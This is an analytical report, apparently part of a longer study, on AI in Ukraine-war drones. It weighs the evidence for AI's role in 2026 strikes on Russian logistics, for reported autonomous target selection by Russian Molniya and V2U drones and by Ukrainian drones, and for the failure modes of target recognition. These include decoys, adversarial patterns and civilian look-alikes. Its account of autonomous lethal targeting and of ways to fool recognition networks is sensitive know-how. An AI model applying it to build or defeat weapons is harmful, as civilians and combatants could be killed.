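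The claim did not include a starting figure or the share of the drones that carried AI. Other counts at least make a large increase believable. *How Ukraine's new middle strike drone campaign aims to strangle Russian logistics* (Kyiv Independent, 2026) reports that the monitoring group Tochnyi located 55 strikes on supply vehicles in April and 130 in May. *Syrsky summarised the results of the strikes against the enemy in June* (The Public) gives then commander-in-chief Oleksandr Syrskyi's totals for all mid-range strikes. *Supplying Crimea is turning into a nightmare* (Axe, 2026) reports truck hits for August and September.

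| Count | Earlier | Later | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks in the R-280 corridor (ACLED) | 20–25 a month, January–February | 80, April | 3.2 to 4 times |
| Located strikes on supply vehicles (Tochnyi) | 55, April | 130, May | 2.4 times |
| All mid-range strikes (Syrskyi) | nearly 2,000, May | about 3,400, June | 1.7 times |
| Truck hits (Axe) | 630, August | 770, September | 1.2 times |

Counts based on video can mislead, as Meduza's *For years, Ukrainian strikes stalled within a few kilometers of the front* (2026) explains. One analyst found about 500 damaged trucks in videos from 48 days, yet volunteers had mapped only 270 such strikes since the start of the year. A count can therefore rise because units publish more footage or volunteers work faster.

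Meduza instead measured each strike's distance from the front. This measure is more reliable as long as distant strikes are as easy to locate as close ones. After years of little change, the median distance grew in May and June from a few kilometres to a few dozen. The increase appeared in the south and on the main axes of the Russian offensive in the Donbas, but not from the Sumy region down to the Siverskyi Donets river. This difference probably reflects where Ukrainian commanders chose to send their new drones.

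The damage to bridges is easier to confirm. *Ukraine tightens the noose around occupied Crimea* (Rushton, 2026) reports that Ukrainian drones destroyed the Chonhar bridges in June and that a strike on 17 November brought down a road section of the Crimean Bridge. An analyst told Rushton that passenger trains still crossed on the railway section, reportedly at 25 to 30 km/h instead of up to 120. But these strikes are poor evidence of AI target recognition, because bridges don't move and their coordinates are public. Navigating by landmarks may have helped the drones reach the bridges.

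### What else changed in 2026

The number of hits depends on three factors:

hits = drones launched × share that get through × share of those that hit

If Ukraine launched twice as many drones, the share that got through rose by half, and the share of those that hit their targets rose by a third, hits would quadruple (2 × 1.5 × 1.33), even though accuracy had improved only modestly. AI could affect both shares, through route planning as well as guidance, but so could many other changes.

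Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine contracted for five times as many mid-range strike systems in 2026 as in 2025. Contracts don't show how many drones were launched, and many of these had probably not arrived by June. If launches had also risen fivefold by then, a fourfold rise in destruction would mean that the average drone achieved less than before. A programme called Logistics Lockdown added more money in late May. Euromaidan Press (2026) says it directs funds to the most effective units through the points scheme and buys mid-range drones centrally.

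Russian air defences were also weaker. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) collected visual evidence of at least 107 strikes on Russian air-defence systems and radars between November 2025 and late May. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, claimed in an interview for Arhirova's *Ukraine's drone chief says push to cripple Russia in Crimea* (2026) that more than 300 air-defence assets, including jammers, had been destroyed. The timing fits this explanation, because the surge in attacks on trucks followed the attacks on radars. The ministry made striking air defences a priority, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine says middle-strike drone operations are increasing pressure on Russian military infrastructure*.

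Meduza gives the most credit to the Hornet, a drone from a company owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. It costs about $5,000 and flies 150 to 200 km. It has semi-autonomous targeting, but Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine's Azov unit had also fitted it with a Starlink satellite link, which greatly increased its range and resistance to jamming.

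Satellite links complicate the case for AI more than anything else, because they can let an operator watch and steer a drone more than 100 km away, which solves much the same problem as terminal guidance. Russian military bloggers credit the Hornet's success to both the link and the guidance. Brovdi stressed the link, saying that wherever Starlink reaches in Crimea, his forces need an average of three drones to destroy even the best-defended target.

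Planning also improved. The Institute for the Study of War points to new corps headquarters and to the compulsory use of Delta since August 2025, which gave staffs a better view of Russian weaknesses. Russian forces lost access to Starlink on 1 February. The institute finds "no single reason" for Ukraine's gains. That seems the best reading of the evidence, with AI contributing an unknown amount.

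Changes on the front line are even harder to attribute to AI. By the institute's count, Russia gained an average of 2.9 square kilometres a day in the first four months of 2026, down from 9.76 a year earlier. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, links the slowdown to the mid-range strikes. But much of it came before the heaviest attacks on supply trucks, so those attacks can't have caused all of it.

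### A Ukrainian platoon against an American brigade

Exercises come closer to a controlled comparison, because both sides operate on the same ground at the same time and observers can record what happens. In his Modern War Institute article, Andreasen describes an exercise at a US training centre in Germany in which a platoon-sized group of Ukrainian drone specialists stopped an American armoured brigade "in its tracks". A platoon usually has a few dozen soldiers and an armoured brigade several thousand.

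Andreasen credits the way the Ukrainians were organised. They had constant reconnaissance, specialised strike and electronic warfare crews, Delta, direct contact between crews, and authority to act without asking a distant headquarters. The Americans often saw parts of the same fight, but information moved through their formation too slowly. Andreasen doesn't list AI as a factor, although Avengers may have supplied some alerts through Delta. Terminal guidance probably mattered little, since drones don't normally hit real tanks in an exercise.

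He gives no date, losses or rules for the exercise. The rules could matter a great deal, for example if they limited how far the brigade could jam the drones or shell their crews. It was also a single exercise. The result is good evidence that a small, well-connected drone force can paralyse a much larger one that isn't ready for it. But the two sides differed in experience, equipment, software and command, so the result can't show which advantage was decisive.

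Repeating the exercise with the same Ukrainian team, but without Avengers or any other target recognition software, would help show how much AI contributed. If the team still stopped the brigade, AI could hardly be the main reason. Andreasen suggests useful measurements for such a test, including how often someone has to copy data by hand and how well a unit works when its links fail. He also wants exercises to include decoys, duplicate reports and outdated target locations, which would show whether AI alerts help or mislead.

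### Robots, factories or adaptation

Enthusiasts see a change in the nature of war. Tucker (2026), in *How Ukraine won the first great robot war*, attributes Ukraine's improved position to air and ground drones, autonomy and swarming. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes war at "machine speed", but he also says victory will require industrial capacity and adaptable institutions. Trench Art's *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (2026) describes autonomous drones "pummeling" Russian supply lines.

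The claim about swarming is the weakest. Kostiuk and colleagues found that Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer typically flew three to eight drones at a time. Soldiers doubted that much larger groups would work soon, because communications are unreliable, networks become overloaded and the drones cost more.

Sceptics point to mass production. The Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output at about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, a 900-fold increase. No plausible improvement in accuracy is that large. ACLED attributes the supply campaign's results to cheap munitions and weakened air defences, and its analysis doesn't mention AI. ACLED compares drones costing less than $50,000 with a $2 million Storm Shadow cruise missile. Ukraine can send at least 40 drones for the price of one missile, so it can afford to attack a bridge again after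 Russia repairs it.

Kostiuk and colleagues' February 2026 study for Ifri gives some support to both sides. It calls AI a "process accelerator" and says that integrating software and information is a main driver of the speed of operations. Yet its summary also calls AI the "strategic game-changer" of 2025, and its chapter on drones predicts that the advantage will go to whichever side first uses AI on a mass scale. That prediction may prove right, but the study's evidence shows AI currently being used for narrow functions and with small groups of drones, which fits "process accelerator" better.

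Other analysts put more weight on how quickly the enemy adapts. In 2025 Russia ran its own successful campaign against supply routes, led by a drone unit called Rubikon, which helped it take Pokrovsk after 22 months. Ukraine began hunting Rubikon's operators, and by early 2026 the unit was much less effective, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The institute expects Russia to adapt to Ukraine's mid-range drones too.

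Russia has tried several ways to protect its supplies. In May it closed the R-280 to military traffic and introduced escorts, and attacks fell for a few weeks. It then moved supplies to side roads, railways, ferries and pontoon bridges, and Ukraine attacked those. By September trucks were travelling in convoys with their own air defence, but Axe still reported the highest monthly number of hits that year.

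More hits don't always cause more disruption. Meduza's *Ukraine's long-range strikes are reaching twice as deep* (2026) found that attacks on Russian oil refineries had their greatest effect in late summer and early autumn of 2025. By mid-autumn, operators had learned to repair damage quickly or use spare capacity.

### What data would isolate the effect of AI

The most useful record would cover every drone launched, including those that missed or disappeared. It would show whether the drone had AI on board, whether the crew used it, whether the radio or satellite link was working, what air defences it faced and what it hit. Delta's strike counts leave out misses, so they can't provide such a record on their own.

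Even with complete records, analysts could overestimate the effect of AI guidance if the best crews received the best drones. Assigning guidance modules at random to otherwise identical drones would prevent this. If commanders found that unacceptable, analysts could compare units that already have the modules with similar units still waiting for them. Suppose one brigade's hit rate rises from 20% to 45% after it receives the modules, while a similar brigade without them goes from 20% to 30% over the same months. The modules would account for about 15 of the 25 percentage points, provided that no other change affected only one of the brigades.

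To measure the effect on the war, analysts would also need to know how much fuel and ammunition still reached Russian units, and only Russia has good figures for that.

Russian jamming may provide another test of whether AI changes results. Brovdi expects Russia's new jammers to weaken Starlink to some degree. If drones with target recognition keep hitting trucks where the Starlink connection fails, while similar drones without target recognition begin to miss, that would be much better evidence of AI's effect than a rising total of strikes.

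## Have weapons in this war chosen their own targets?

If Russia learns to jam Starlink over Crimea, Ukraine could respond with drones that look for a target themselves after losing contact with their pilots. Both armies appear to have tried such drones already. The evidence for Russia's attempts includes drones that Ukraine has recovered and examined, while the evidence for Ukraine's is little more than what a manufacturer and a former minister have told journalists.

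A weapon that selects its own target may have many possible targets or only a few. One drone might fly to a petrol station that a person picked, where software decides what to hit. Another might search a square kilometre of the front and attack whatever it recognises. Software makes the final choice in both cases, but the first drone has much less to choose from, because a site 50 metres square covers only one four-hundredth of a square kilometre.

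### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. One of them, a cheap fixed-wing Molniya, killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. On 24 August The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had guided the drone. Its sources were Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's detailed summary of the article.

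The investigators found cameras on the drones but no antennas for communicating with an operator. Some of the drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, so the blast can't explain the missing antennas. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before the attack. The missing antennas rule out a pilot steering by radio, but the drones could have flown to stored coordinates.

The drone that killed the three civilians was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. This is consistent with the missing antennas and suggests that no pilot was aiming the drone, since a pilot would need live video. Fibre-optic drones don't transmit radio signals either, but they carry a spool of cable that investigators could hardly overlook.

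The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars and can run a neural network on live video. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two drones and photographed the module in each. Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the modules were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), so the hardware is the part of the account that depends least on the investigators' claims.

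The computer's data was unencrypted and included pictures of terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera's view to stay on course. This slightly weakens the case that the drone selected its own targets, because a drone that only navigated by landmarks would also need a camera, a processor and stored pictures.

The best evidence of target selection is the code. Ukrainian experts said it showed which kinds of object Russia had trained the software to recognise and attack, reportedly including propane tanks. A drone doesn't need such a list to navigate, but the list would not prove much by itself, since the standard public version of the YOLO detector recognises 80 kinds of object, including animals and food. Target selection depends on the code that turns a recognised object into a flight command, and Meduza and The Insider give only the experts' description of that code.

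Ukrainian officials believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, and that on the approach its software was supposed to pick out an object there, such as a propane tank, and steer into it. A person probably chose the site, since Russia was deliberately attacking petrol stations that week, according to Ukrainian Photographers' *Tragedy in Vyshneve and ballistic strikes on the capital* (2026). Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) described the deaths as "without a human in the loop", which leaves out the person who reportedly chose the station.

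The drone failed to get around a building near the station and exploded there without reaching a tank. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* says it crashed into a wall. So even if the software had selected a propane tank, it hadn't selected the people who died. The crash also makes it harder to establish whether the software had selected a tank at all. A direct hit on one would have been some evidence that the drone was aiming at it, but a drone flying towards coordinates in the middle of the station, without recognising any target, might have hit the same wall.

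Another gap, as Meduza notes, is that the newspaper showed no wreckage from the drone that caused the three deaths. Drones launched together probably carried the same software, but Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May, and engineers running a test might well load different versions to compare them.

Ukraine also has an interest in how the world sees this attack, since the story supports its case for tighter sanctions. That is a reason to want an outside laboratory to examine the code, but not to dismiss the findings. The investigators' account is fairly restrained, because they attribute the choice of the petrol station to a person.

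### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Ukraine may have let software choose targets much more freely about two years earlier. In June 2026 the drone manufacturer Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy told the magazine New Scientist about a test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. Gerald Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), in Small Wars Journal, describes the claim that ten drones in "Terminator mode" cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked without human approval. An earlier item in the same journal, *Line Crossed?* (2026), says that they were quadcopters and that two Russian soldiers died.

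In this account, people chose only the area. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. If he meant this literally, the software only had to detect a person or a vehicle. It didn't have to tell a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, so the crew would have had to be sure that no Ukrainian soldiers or civilians were there.

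Kokhanovskyy also said there was no connection to the drones and no video, so it is unclear how anyone knows what they hit. According to InternetUA's Ukrainian-language summary of the New Scientist article, destroyed equipment and dead soldiers were later found in the area where the drones had been working. But Chasiv Yar was a heavily contested town, and artillery or piloted drones could have killed them. A second drone filming from above could have shown what the first drones hit, but none of these reports mentions one.

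The date is also uncertain. Mako puts the test around mid-2024, and AVBrief and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) both say 2024. InternetUA says "about two years ago" but also "during the Ukrainian counteroffensive", which normally means the summer of 2023. With an exact date, researchers could look for other footage from the same place and find out which units were there.

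The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and Mako thinks it is unlikely to, because it officially says it does not field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. According to Tom's Hardware, Kokhanovskyy made the claim at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, though that does not mean the embassy endorsed it. *Line Crossed?* says that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, but that manufacturer is Kokhanovskyy, the source of the claim.

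He had a commercial reason to exaggerate, but two deaths from ten drones is a weak result to advertise, and he said his company had not repeated the trial. Software that can detect a person in a video was also widely available by 2024. His story is plausible, but it is one man's account, and he has offered no public record of the event.

### Fedorov's statement about Crimea

In an interview that The New York Times published on 31 July 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, who had been Ukraine's defence minister until two weeks earlier, said that the country's armed forces were testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. According to Meduza, there were no reports of deaths in these tests as of 24 August.

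Fedorov was in a position to know, and his acknowledgement was awkward given Ukraine's official position, so there is reason to believe that trials are taking place. That doesn't show how many drones were involved, what they searched for, whether a person could stop them, or how often they were right. It would be especially useful to know the type of target, because few civilian objects look like a large air-defence radar, while an army fuel tanker can look exactly like a civilian one.

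His other statements suggest experiments rather than routine use. NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible* (2026), covering the same interview, reports that he described independent attacks as part of the "next stage" of military development. In June, while still minister, he had told the broadcaster TSN that the next step would be cheap drones that search for targets and destroy them. He expected Russia to counter Ukraine's mid-range drones eventually, and Ukraine would then need something new, according to dev.ua's *Fedorov* (2026).

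Yet Fedorov had announced something very similar a year before. On 29 May 2025 he said that a "mother drone" had flown its first combat mission. It could carry two FPV drones up to 300 km behind enemy lines, where, he said, "AI independently identifies and selects targets". Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's AI-powered 'mother drone' sees first combat use, minister says* reported the claim. If this was accurate, Ukraine already had in 2025 what he called the next step in 2026. But he may have been describing what the system was designed to do, or using "selects" loosely for software that follows a target a person has already assigned. The same doubt applies to his brief statement about Crimea.

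### How Russia moved towards autonomy

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes several Russian manufacturers whose progress bore little relation to how boldly they advertised. It draws on Russian documents and Telegram channels, and on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

The company Kronshtadt made some of the most ambitious promises. In 2021 it presented a combat aircraft that would lead a swarm of up to ten small drones and reassign their tasks in flight. Bondar found no verifiable evidence that such a swarm had reached the battlefield. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

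ZALA Aero, which makes the Lancet attack drone, has made more practical progress. One Lancet operator described an AI feature called "Ira" that he can switch on for the final approach, after a person has selected the target. Even this limited use of AI is hard to verify from video. The company credited a Lancet with hitting a fast Ukrainian sea drone, but Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the Lancet's flight path suggested human control.

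The Molniya, made of foam and plywood, began in the garages of engineers and volunteers. It first appeared in combat in May 2024 and initially cost about $300. The state then paid for mass production, and in September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s, compared with 400 Lancets. Bondar says that all mass-produced versions have basic terminal guidance. An operator locks on to a target, and the software follows a moving object that stands out from its background, without recognizing whether it is a tank or a tractor.

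The software that investigators described in Zaporizhzhia would be a considerable advance on this. A propane tank doesn't move, so the drone would have to recognise it by its appearance. The timing fits what the electronic warfare specialist Serhii Beskrestnov told Radio NV the day after the attack, that Russia had begun to add AI to ordinary Molniyas (*Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next*, 2026).

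### The V2U

Russia had probably tested much of the technology on another drone, the V2U. It carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and flies 40 to 60 km, or more than 100 km with a petrol engine. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* reports signs that Russia was using it by February 2025. In mid-May, Beskrestnov estimated 30 to 50 flights a day in three areas of the front. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast* cites Ukrainian military intelligence as saying that the drone operated mainly in the Sumy region.

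The most informative evidence is how the V2U drone's equipment changed. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for the mobile phone network, so an operator could probably communicate with them. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link. They navigated with onboard sensors, including a laser to measure height above the ground, and carried a Jetson Orin computer to process video. Removing the modem makes sense only if the drone can finish its mission alone, though that mission might still be to hit a fixed point on a map.

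Bondar says the drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, an object detector, but also that it recognises vehicles, infrastructure and people from contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". These descriptions are hard to reconcile, because YOLOv5 normally gives each object it finds a class such as "car" or "person". A drone that follows contrast and movement may attack anything that stands out, because it has no classes it could be set to leave alone.

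She writes in her summary that Russia "has likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system", but she often drops the "likely" later in the report. The evidence better supports the cautious wording, especially for claims about what happened in particular attacks.

In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar takes this as a sign that the drones made decisions as a group. But the V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the seven drones. The circling could also have been a programmed routine. And someone watching from the ground could not have known that the drones had left their planned route without knowing what that route was.

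The evidence for swarming is similarly indirect. V2Us fly in groups of six or seven at different heights and have distinctive markings on their wings. Bondar suggests each drone may use its camera to recognise the others, which would let them coordinate without radio, but says she can't confirm this inference. The markings might equally help Russian crews tell the drones apart before launch.

Russia was still using V2Us in 2026. They attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May, two months before the strike in Zaporizhzhia, according to Beskrestnov in Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). By then Russia may have settled on a method in which planners pick a type of site with large, easily recognised objects and software steers the drone for the last few metres. Petrol stations would suit that method because their tanks stay in one place.

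It is unclear whether the three people in Zaporizhzhia were the first civilians to die in such an attack. Bondar called the attack the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system causing civilian deaths, according to The Insider. But her April report said that Russia kept developing the V2U "despite resulting civilian casualties". Casualties include the wounded, so both statements could be accurate. Earlier victims may also have died in attacks that nobody could link to autonomous software.

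### Where the computers come from

To find out who makes the electronics, Bondar used a public database in which Ukrainian military intelligence lists foreign parts from captured Russian weapons. It had more than 5,350 entries in January 2026. She picked out 705 parts from drones that could support AI:

| Type of part | Number | Share from US-based companies |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | 57% |
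| Memory | 122 | 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | 38% |

Chinese companies made less than 9% of the 705 parts. This share doesn't measure China's role in supplying Russia, because the parts are counted by where their manufacturer has its headquarters, not by who sold them to Russia. Bondar describes China as the main channel through which restricted chips reach Russia. Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons come through China, according to The Insider.

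The trade in Jetson Orins, for example, is hard to stop because they are civilian products for robots and computer vision that ordinary resellers stock. Nvidia denied selling them in Russia but said it couldn't track every device after the first sale. In August 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding one, marked as made in March 2025, in Russia's new S-71M Monokhrom cruise missile, so Russia can't have been relying only on stocks from before the 2022 sanctions.

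The number of parts is a poor guide to the number of autonomous drones. Bondar counted every processor that could in theory support AI, and the sensors she counted include gyroscopes and accelerometers, which piloted drones also need to fly steadily. She acknowledges that finding these parts doesn't confirm that a drone operates autonomously.

The Shahed shows how easy it is to misjudge what a drone can do from its hardware. The database includes an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer from a Shahed-136. In 2025 the Ukrainian general Vladyslav Klochkov said that a version called the MS001 "sees, analyzes, decides, and strikes without external commands", according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. But in July and September 2026, Beskrestnov still said it was only a matter of time before Shaheds used AI to identify targets. Either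 Russia had tested the feature on very few drones, or Klochkov had inferred too much from a powerful computer and a thermal camera.

### What wreckage can't settle

There is strong evidence that Russia has attacked with drones that had no radio link to a pilot. Ukraine has recovered two such models, and foreign reporters have seen one of them. Some of these drones were probably also programmed to choose an object within a site that people had selected, though this depends on Ukrainian experts' reading of the code. Fedorov's statement makes Ukrainian trials in Crimea believable but doesn't show how they went. The only evidence for the killings near Chasiv Yar is Kokhanovskyy's account.

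More wreckage would help answer some of these questions. If investigators recover a working computer, they can copy the neural network, run it on pictures of the petrol station and see which objects it marks. This would show what the drone could recognise and would tend to attack, but not what it did on 6 July.

To establish whether a drone chose its own target, investigators would need the images from the last seconds of the flight. If the network gave a propane tank a score of 0.72 and a parked lorry 0.70, the lorry might score higher from a slightly different angle or with a shadow across the tank. Investigators would also need the settings for that flight, since the crew could have switched off target selection and sent the drone to fixed coordinates with the same software on board.

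Investigators could answer most of this from a log if the drone recorded which object it was following, when it began and why it rejected the others. Engineers often keep such logs during tests to find out why something went wrong. But an explosion may destroy the log, and a drone that never transmits can't send back a copy. Mako points out that weapons of this kind may leave no operator's log or video feed, which makes it harder to reconstruct an attack and easier to deny responsibility.

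Russia's own engineers may not know why the Molniya drone hit a building in Zaporizhzhia either, because anything it recorded stayed in the wreckage, which Ukraine holds.

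## Why does target recognition fail, and can tests show it beforehand?

A neural network can pick the wrong target even when the camera, computer and software all work as designed. The scene may differ from the training pictures, branches may hide most of the vehicle, or the enemy may have put out a decoy. Even a correct answer can lead to an attack on a civilian vehicle, because "truck" describes both an army supply lorry and a grocer's lorry. Testing before use can find many of these errors, but only in situations the testers thought to include.

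### Snow, height and new cameras

Distribution shift, the mismatch between training data and actual use, harms target recognition because training reinforces any clue that works on the training pictures. If most of the tanks in a collection stand on brown fields, a network may rely on the dark hull and the track marks behind it, both of which fresh snow can hide.

A drone's height also affects how large a target appears. In a 640-pixel image with a 40-degree view, a 7-metre tank directly below the drone is about 61 pixels long from 100 metres up, but only about 20 from 300 metres. A camera pointing straight down shows the tank's roof, while one pointing forward shows mostly its front or side.

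A new camera or a changed setting can make recognition fail even at the same height. Many thermal cameras can display heat as either white or black. If a crew switches from white to black, warm engines appear dark instead of bright, and a network trained only on the white setting may miss them. The enemy also changes how its vehicles look, as Russian crews did when they covered their tanks with cages and improvised armour.

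Accuracy can fall very sharply. The radar classifier *AirGuard*, for example, mistook nearly every echo from an unfamiliar electric aircraft for a bird. A network may not give an unfamiliar scene a low score, so a crew may get no warning. Ukraine's defence ministry has not published a breakdown of Avengers' results by season, height or camera.

Engineers can reduce the problem by adding darkened, blurred, rotated or shrunken copies of the training pictures. This prepares the network for changes that somebody anticipated, but a new kind of cage has to appear in real footage before engineers can train the network on it.

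### Vehicles that are partly hidden

Crews at the front park under trees and nets whenever they can. A tank 22 pixels long and 11 wide in an image covers about 240 pixels. If branches hide 70% of it, about 70 pixels remain visible, probably in scattered pieces.

Recognition depends partly on which parts of a vehicle are visible. A gun barrel sticking out of a hedge may be enough to identify a howitzer, while a much larger patch of flat steel could belong to a trailer. A good test would therefore vary both how much of the vehicle is hidden and which parts, and report recall for each case. The ministry has published no such figures for Avengers.

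Circling the spot can help, because gaps in the leaves reveal different parts of the vehicle from different angles. If each view has a 20% chance of producing a detection, five independent views have a 67% chance of producing at least one. They would also raise a 1% false-alarm rate per view to nearly 5% overall. The real gain in detection would be smaller, because neighbouring views are rarely independent.

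### Decoys

*Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia has imported about €110 million worth of inflatable aircraft, tanks, guns and launchers, mostly from China. The trade-data platform Import Genius inferred from the customs code that they were made of plastic sheeting. The full-size models can imitate the heat and radio signals of real vehicles.

Ukraine uses decoys too. Snake Island Institute's *Defense Tech Monthly* (2025) describes modern versions with solar-powered heaters in the gun barrel and smoke launchers that imitate firing. In September 2025, Russian sources released a video of a drone hitting a dummy M777 howitzer.

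According to the Ukrainian ministry, neural networks can tell decoys from real equipment by geometry, texture and engine heat (RBC-Ukraine, June 2026). Each of these clues can help but has a weakness.

A crude copy can be recognized by its shape, but a full-size model can have the right outline from a distance. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* includes a harder case from Ukraine's 42nd Brigade. Russian troops made a damaged tank look like the one that had been firing, and hid the working tank much better in a shelter nearby. The damaged vehicle was a real tank, so neither its shape nor its texture would have revealed that it was a decoy.

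Texture is visible only at close range. With a 640-pixel camera, each pixel covers about 57 cm at 500 metres and 6 cm at 50 metres. Creases in plastic sheeting might be visible at 50 metres, but a drone flying at 100 km/h is then less than two seconds from impact. A sharper camera would show texture from farther away.

Engine heat is easy to fake with a heater, and a real tank may have none after standing all night with its engine off. Software that required engine heat would reject that tank.

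The ministry's claim is believable for simple decoys but unproven for good ones. The ministry gave no test data. To support the claim, it would need to publish the share of decoys the software rejects and the share of real vehicles it rejects by mistake. In a hypothetical example, an area contains 20 real launchers and 80 decoys. Software that rejects 90% of the decoys and 10% of the real launchers would select 18 launchers and 8 decoys. If Russia replaced the decoys with better ones that the software rejected only half the time, the software would select 40 decoys, and more than two-thirds of the attacks would be wasted.

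The Snake Island Institute judged in 2025 that full automation of decoy recognition "remains out of reach". Recognition software and decoys have both improved since then.

Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, expects a new decoy to work best when the enemy first encounters it. After that, a system trained on confirmed examples can learn to label it as a fake. He presents the effect on automated classifiers as a proposal, not an observed result. Maurin served at Pokrovsk and founded a company that makes decoys, so he has relevant experience but also a commercial interest.

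A new decoy loses its advantage only if somebody finds out that it was fake. If a crew hits a plastic howitzer and records it as a real one, the image may enter the training data with the wrong label. The next version of the network would then be more likely to mistake the same kind of decoy for a real howitzer.

People fall for decoys too. The 42nd Brigade's spokesman, Oleksii Falin, described drone operators who search for a gun that has just fired and find the dummy first. A fair test would show the same scenes to experienced operators and to the software.

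Some decoys may already be aimed at AI. Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Mannequins to Set Up Decoy Mobile Fire Team Positions* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Russian troops were posing mannequins in military gear as air-defence crews beside roads. Analysts at the Telegram channel Exilenova+ thought the mannequins were probably meant for drones that select targets themselves, but this is a guess, because a mannequin could fool a pilot just as well.

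### Patterns made to mislead a network

In training, software adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors. An attacker can use much the same mathematics to cause errors by changing the image instead of the weights. The attacker calculates how each pixel affects the score for "tank" and changes the pixels to lower that score. After many rounds, the result may be a pattern that means nothing to a person but stops the network from recognizing the tank.

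Such patterns can work on real objects. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make a network read it as a speed-limit sign. The network did so in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

A tank would be more difficult than the stop sign, which was flat and seen by the camera from close up. The experimenters could also examine the network they were attacking. Paint on a tank would have to work through mud and shadow, from every side, and at distances where a single pixel covers half a metre. An army doesn't normally have the enemy's network, but it might recover one from a drone that failed to explode, as Ukraine did when it found unencrypted data on the computers of Russian Molniya drones. Patterns designed for one network also sometimes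 work on another.

In the best-known and much cruder example from this war, Russian crews laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that this made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. The tyres work by making the bomber look different from the pictures used to train the models. There seems to be little public evidence that either army has used patterns calculated to defeat a particular network.

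### When both sides use the same vehicle

Russia and Ukraine both use Soviet-designed tanks. Both armies also use pickups, vans and fuel tankers, as civilians do. A network can recognise all of these vehicles correctly without identifying whose they are.

Vehicle markings help only at short range. If a pixel covers 31 cm of ground, a painted symbol half a metre across is less than two pixels wide. Mud can hide it, and a crew can paint over it. Better evidence usually comes from outside the image, such as where the vehicle came from, who controls the road, and whether a friendly unit has reported being there.

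On a road with 20 army trucks and 180 civilian ones, a detector that finds every truck and never mistakes anything else for one has perfect recall and precision for the class "truck". If a weapon treated each detection as a military target, 90% of its targets would be civilian.

The same flaw would affect a drone that looks for fuel tanks, because a correctly recognised fuel tank may still be at a civilian site. The software in the Molniya drone that killed three people at a Zaporizhzhia petrol station had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks.

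### Why a soldier is harder to recognise than a tank

A tank is military equipment whatever it is doing, but a person's status depends much more on behaviour. The law of war protects civilians who are not taking part in the fighting, and soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight.

Recognition is difficult partly because some details are too small in the image. From 100 metres up, each pixel of the 640-pixel camera covers 11 cm, so a raised forearm is about one pixel wide and may disappear on a shaky analogue picture. A better camera or a lower pass would solve this.

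Neither would always distinguish a wounded soldier from one lying in ambush. The two soldiers may both be lying still, in the same uniform, with a rifle within reach, and there may be no visible sign that one of them can no longer fight. Similarly, a soldier who has decided to surrender but hasn't yet raised his hands looks the same as he did before he decided.

More training pictures can't supply information that the camera didn't record. They would also be hard to label. Combat footage shows many soldiers under attack but presumably far fewer who are clearly surrendering, and experienced labellers could disagree about a crawling man. A box labelled "infantry" marks where a soldier is, but not whether he can still fight.

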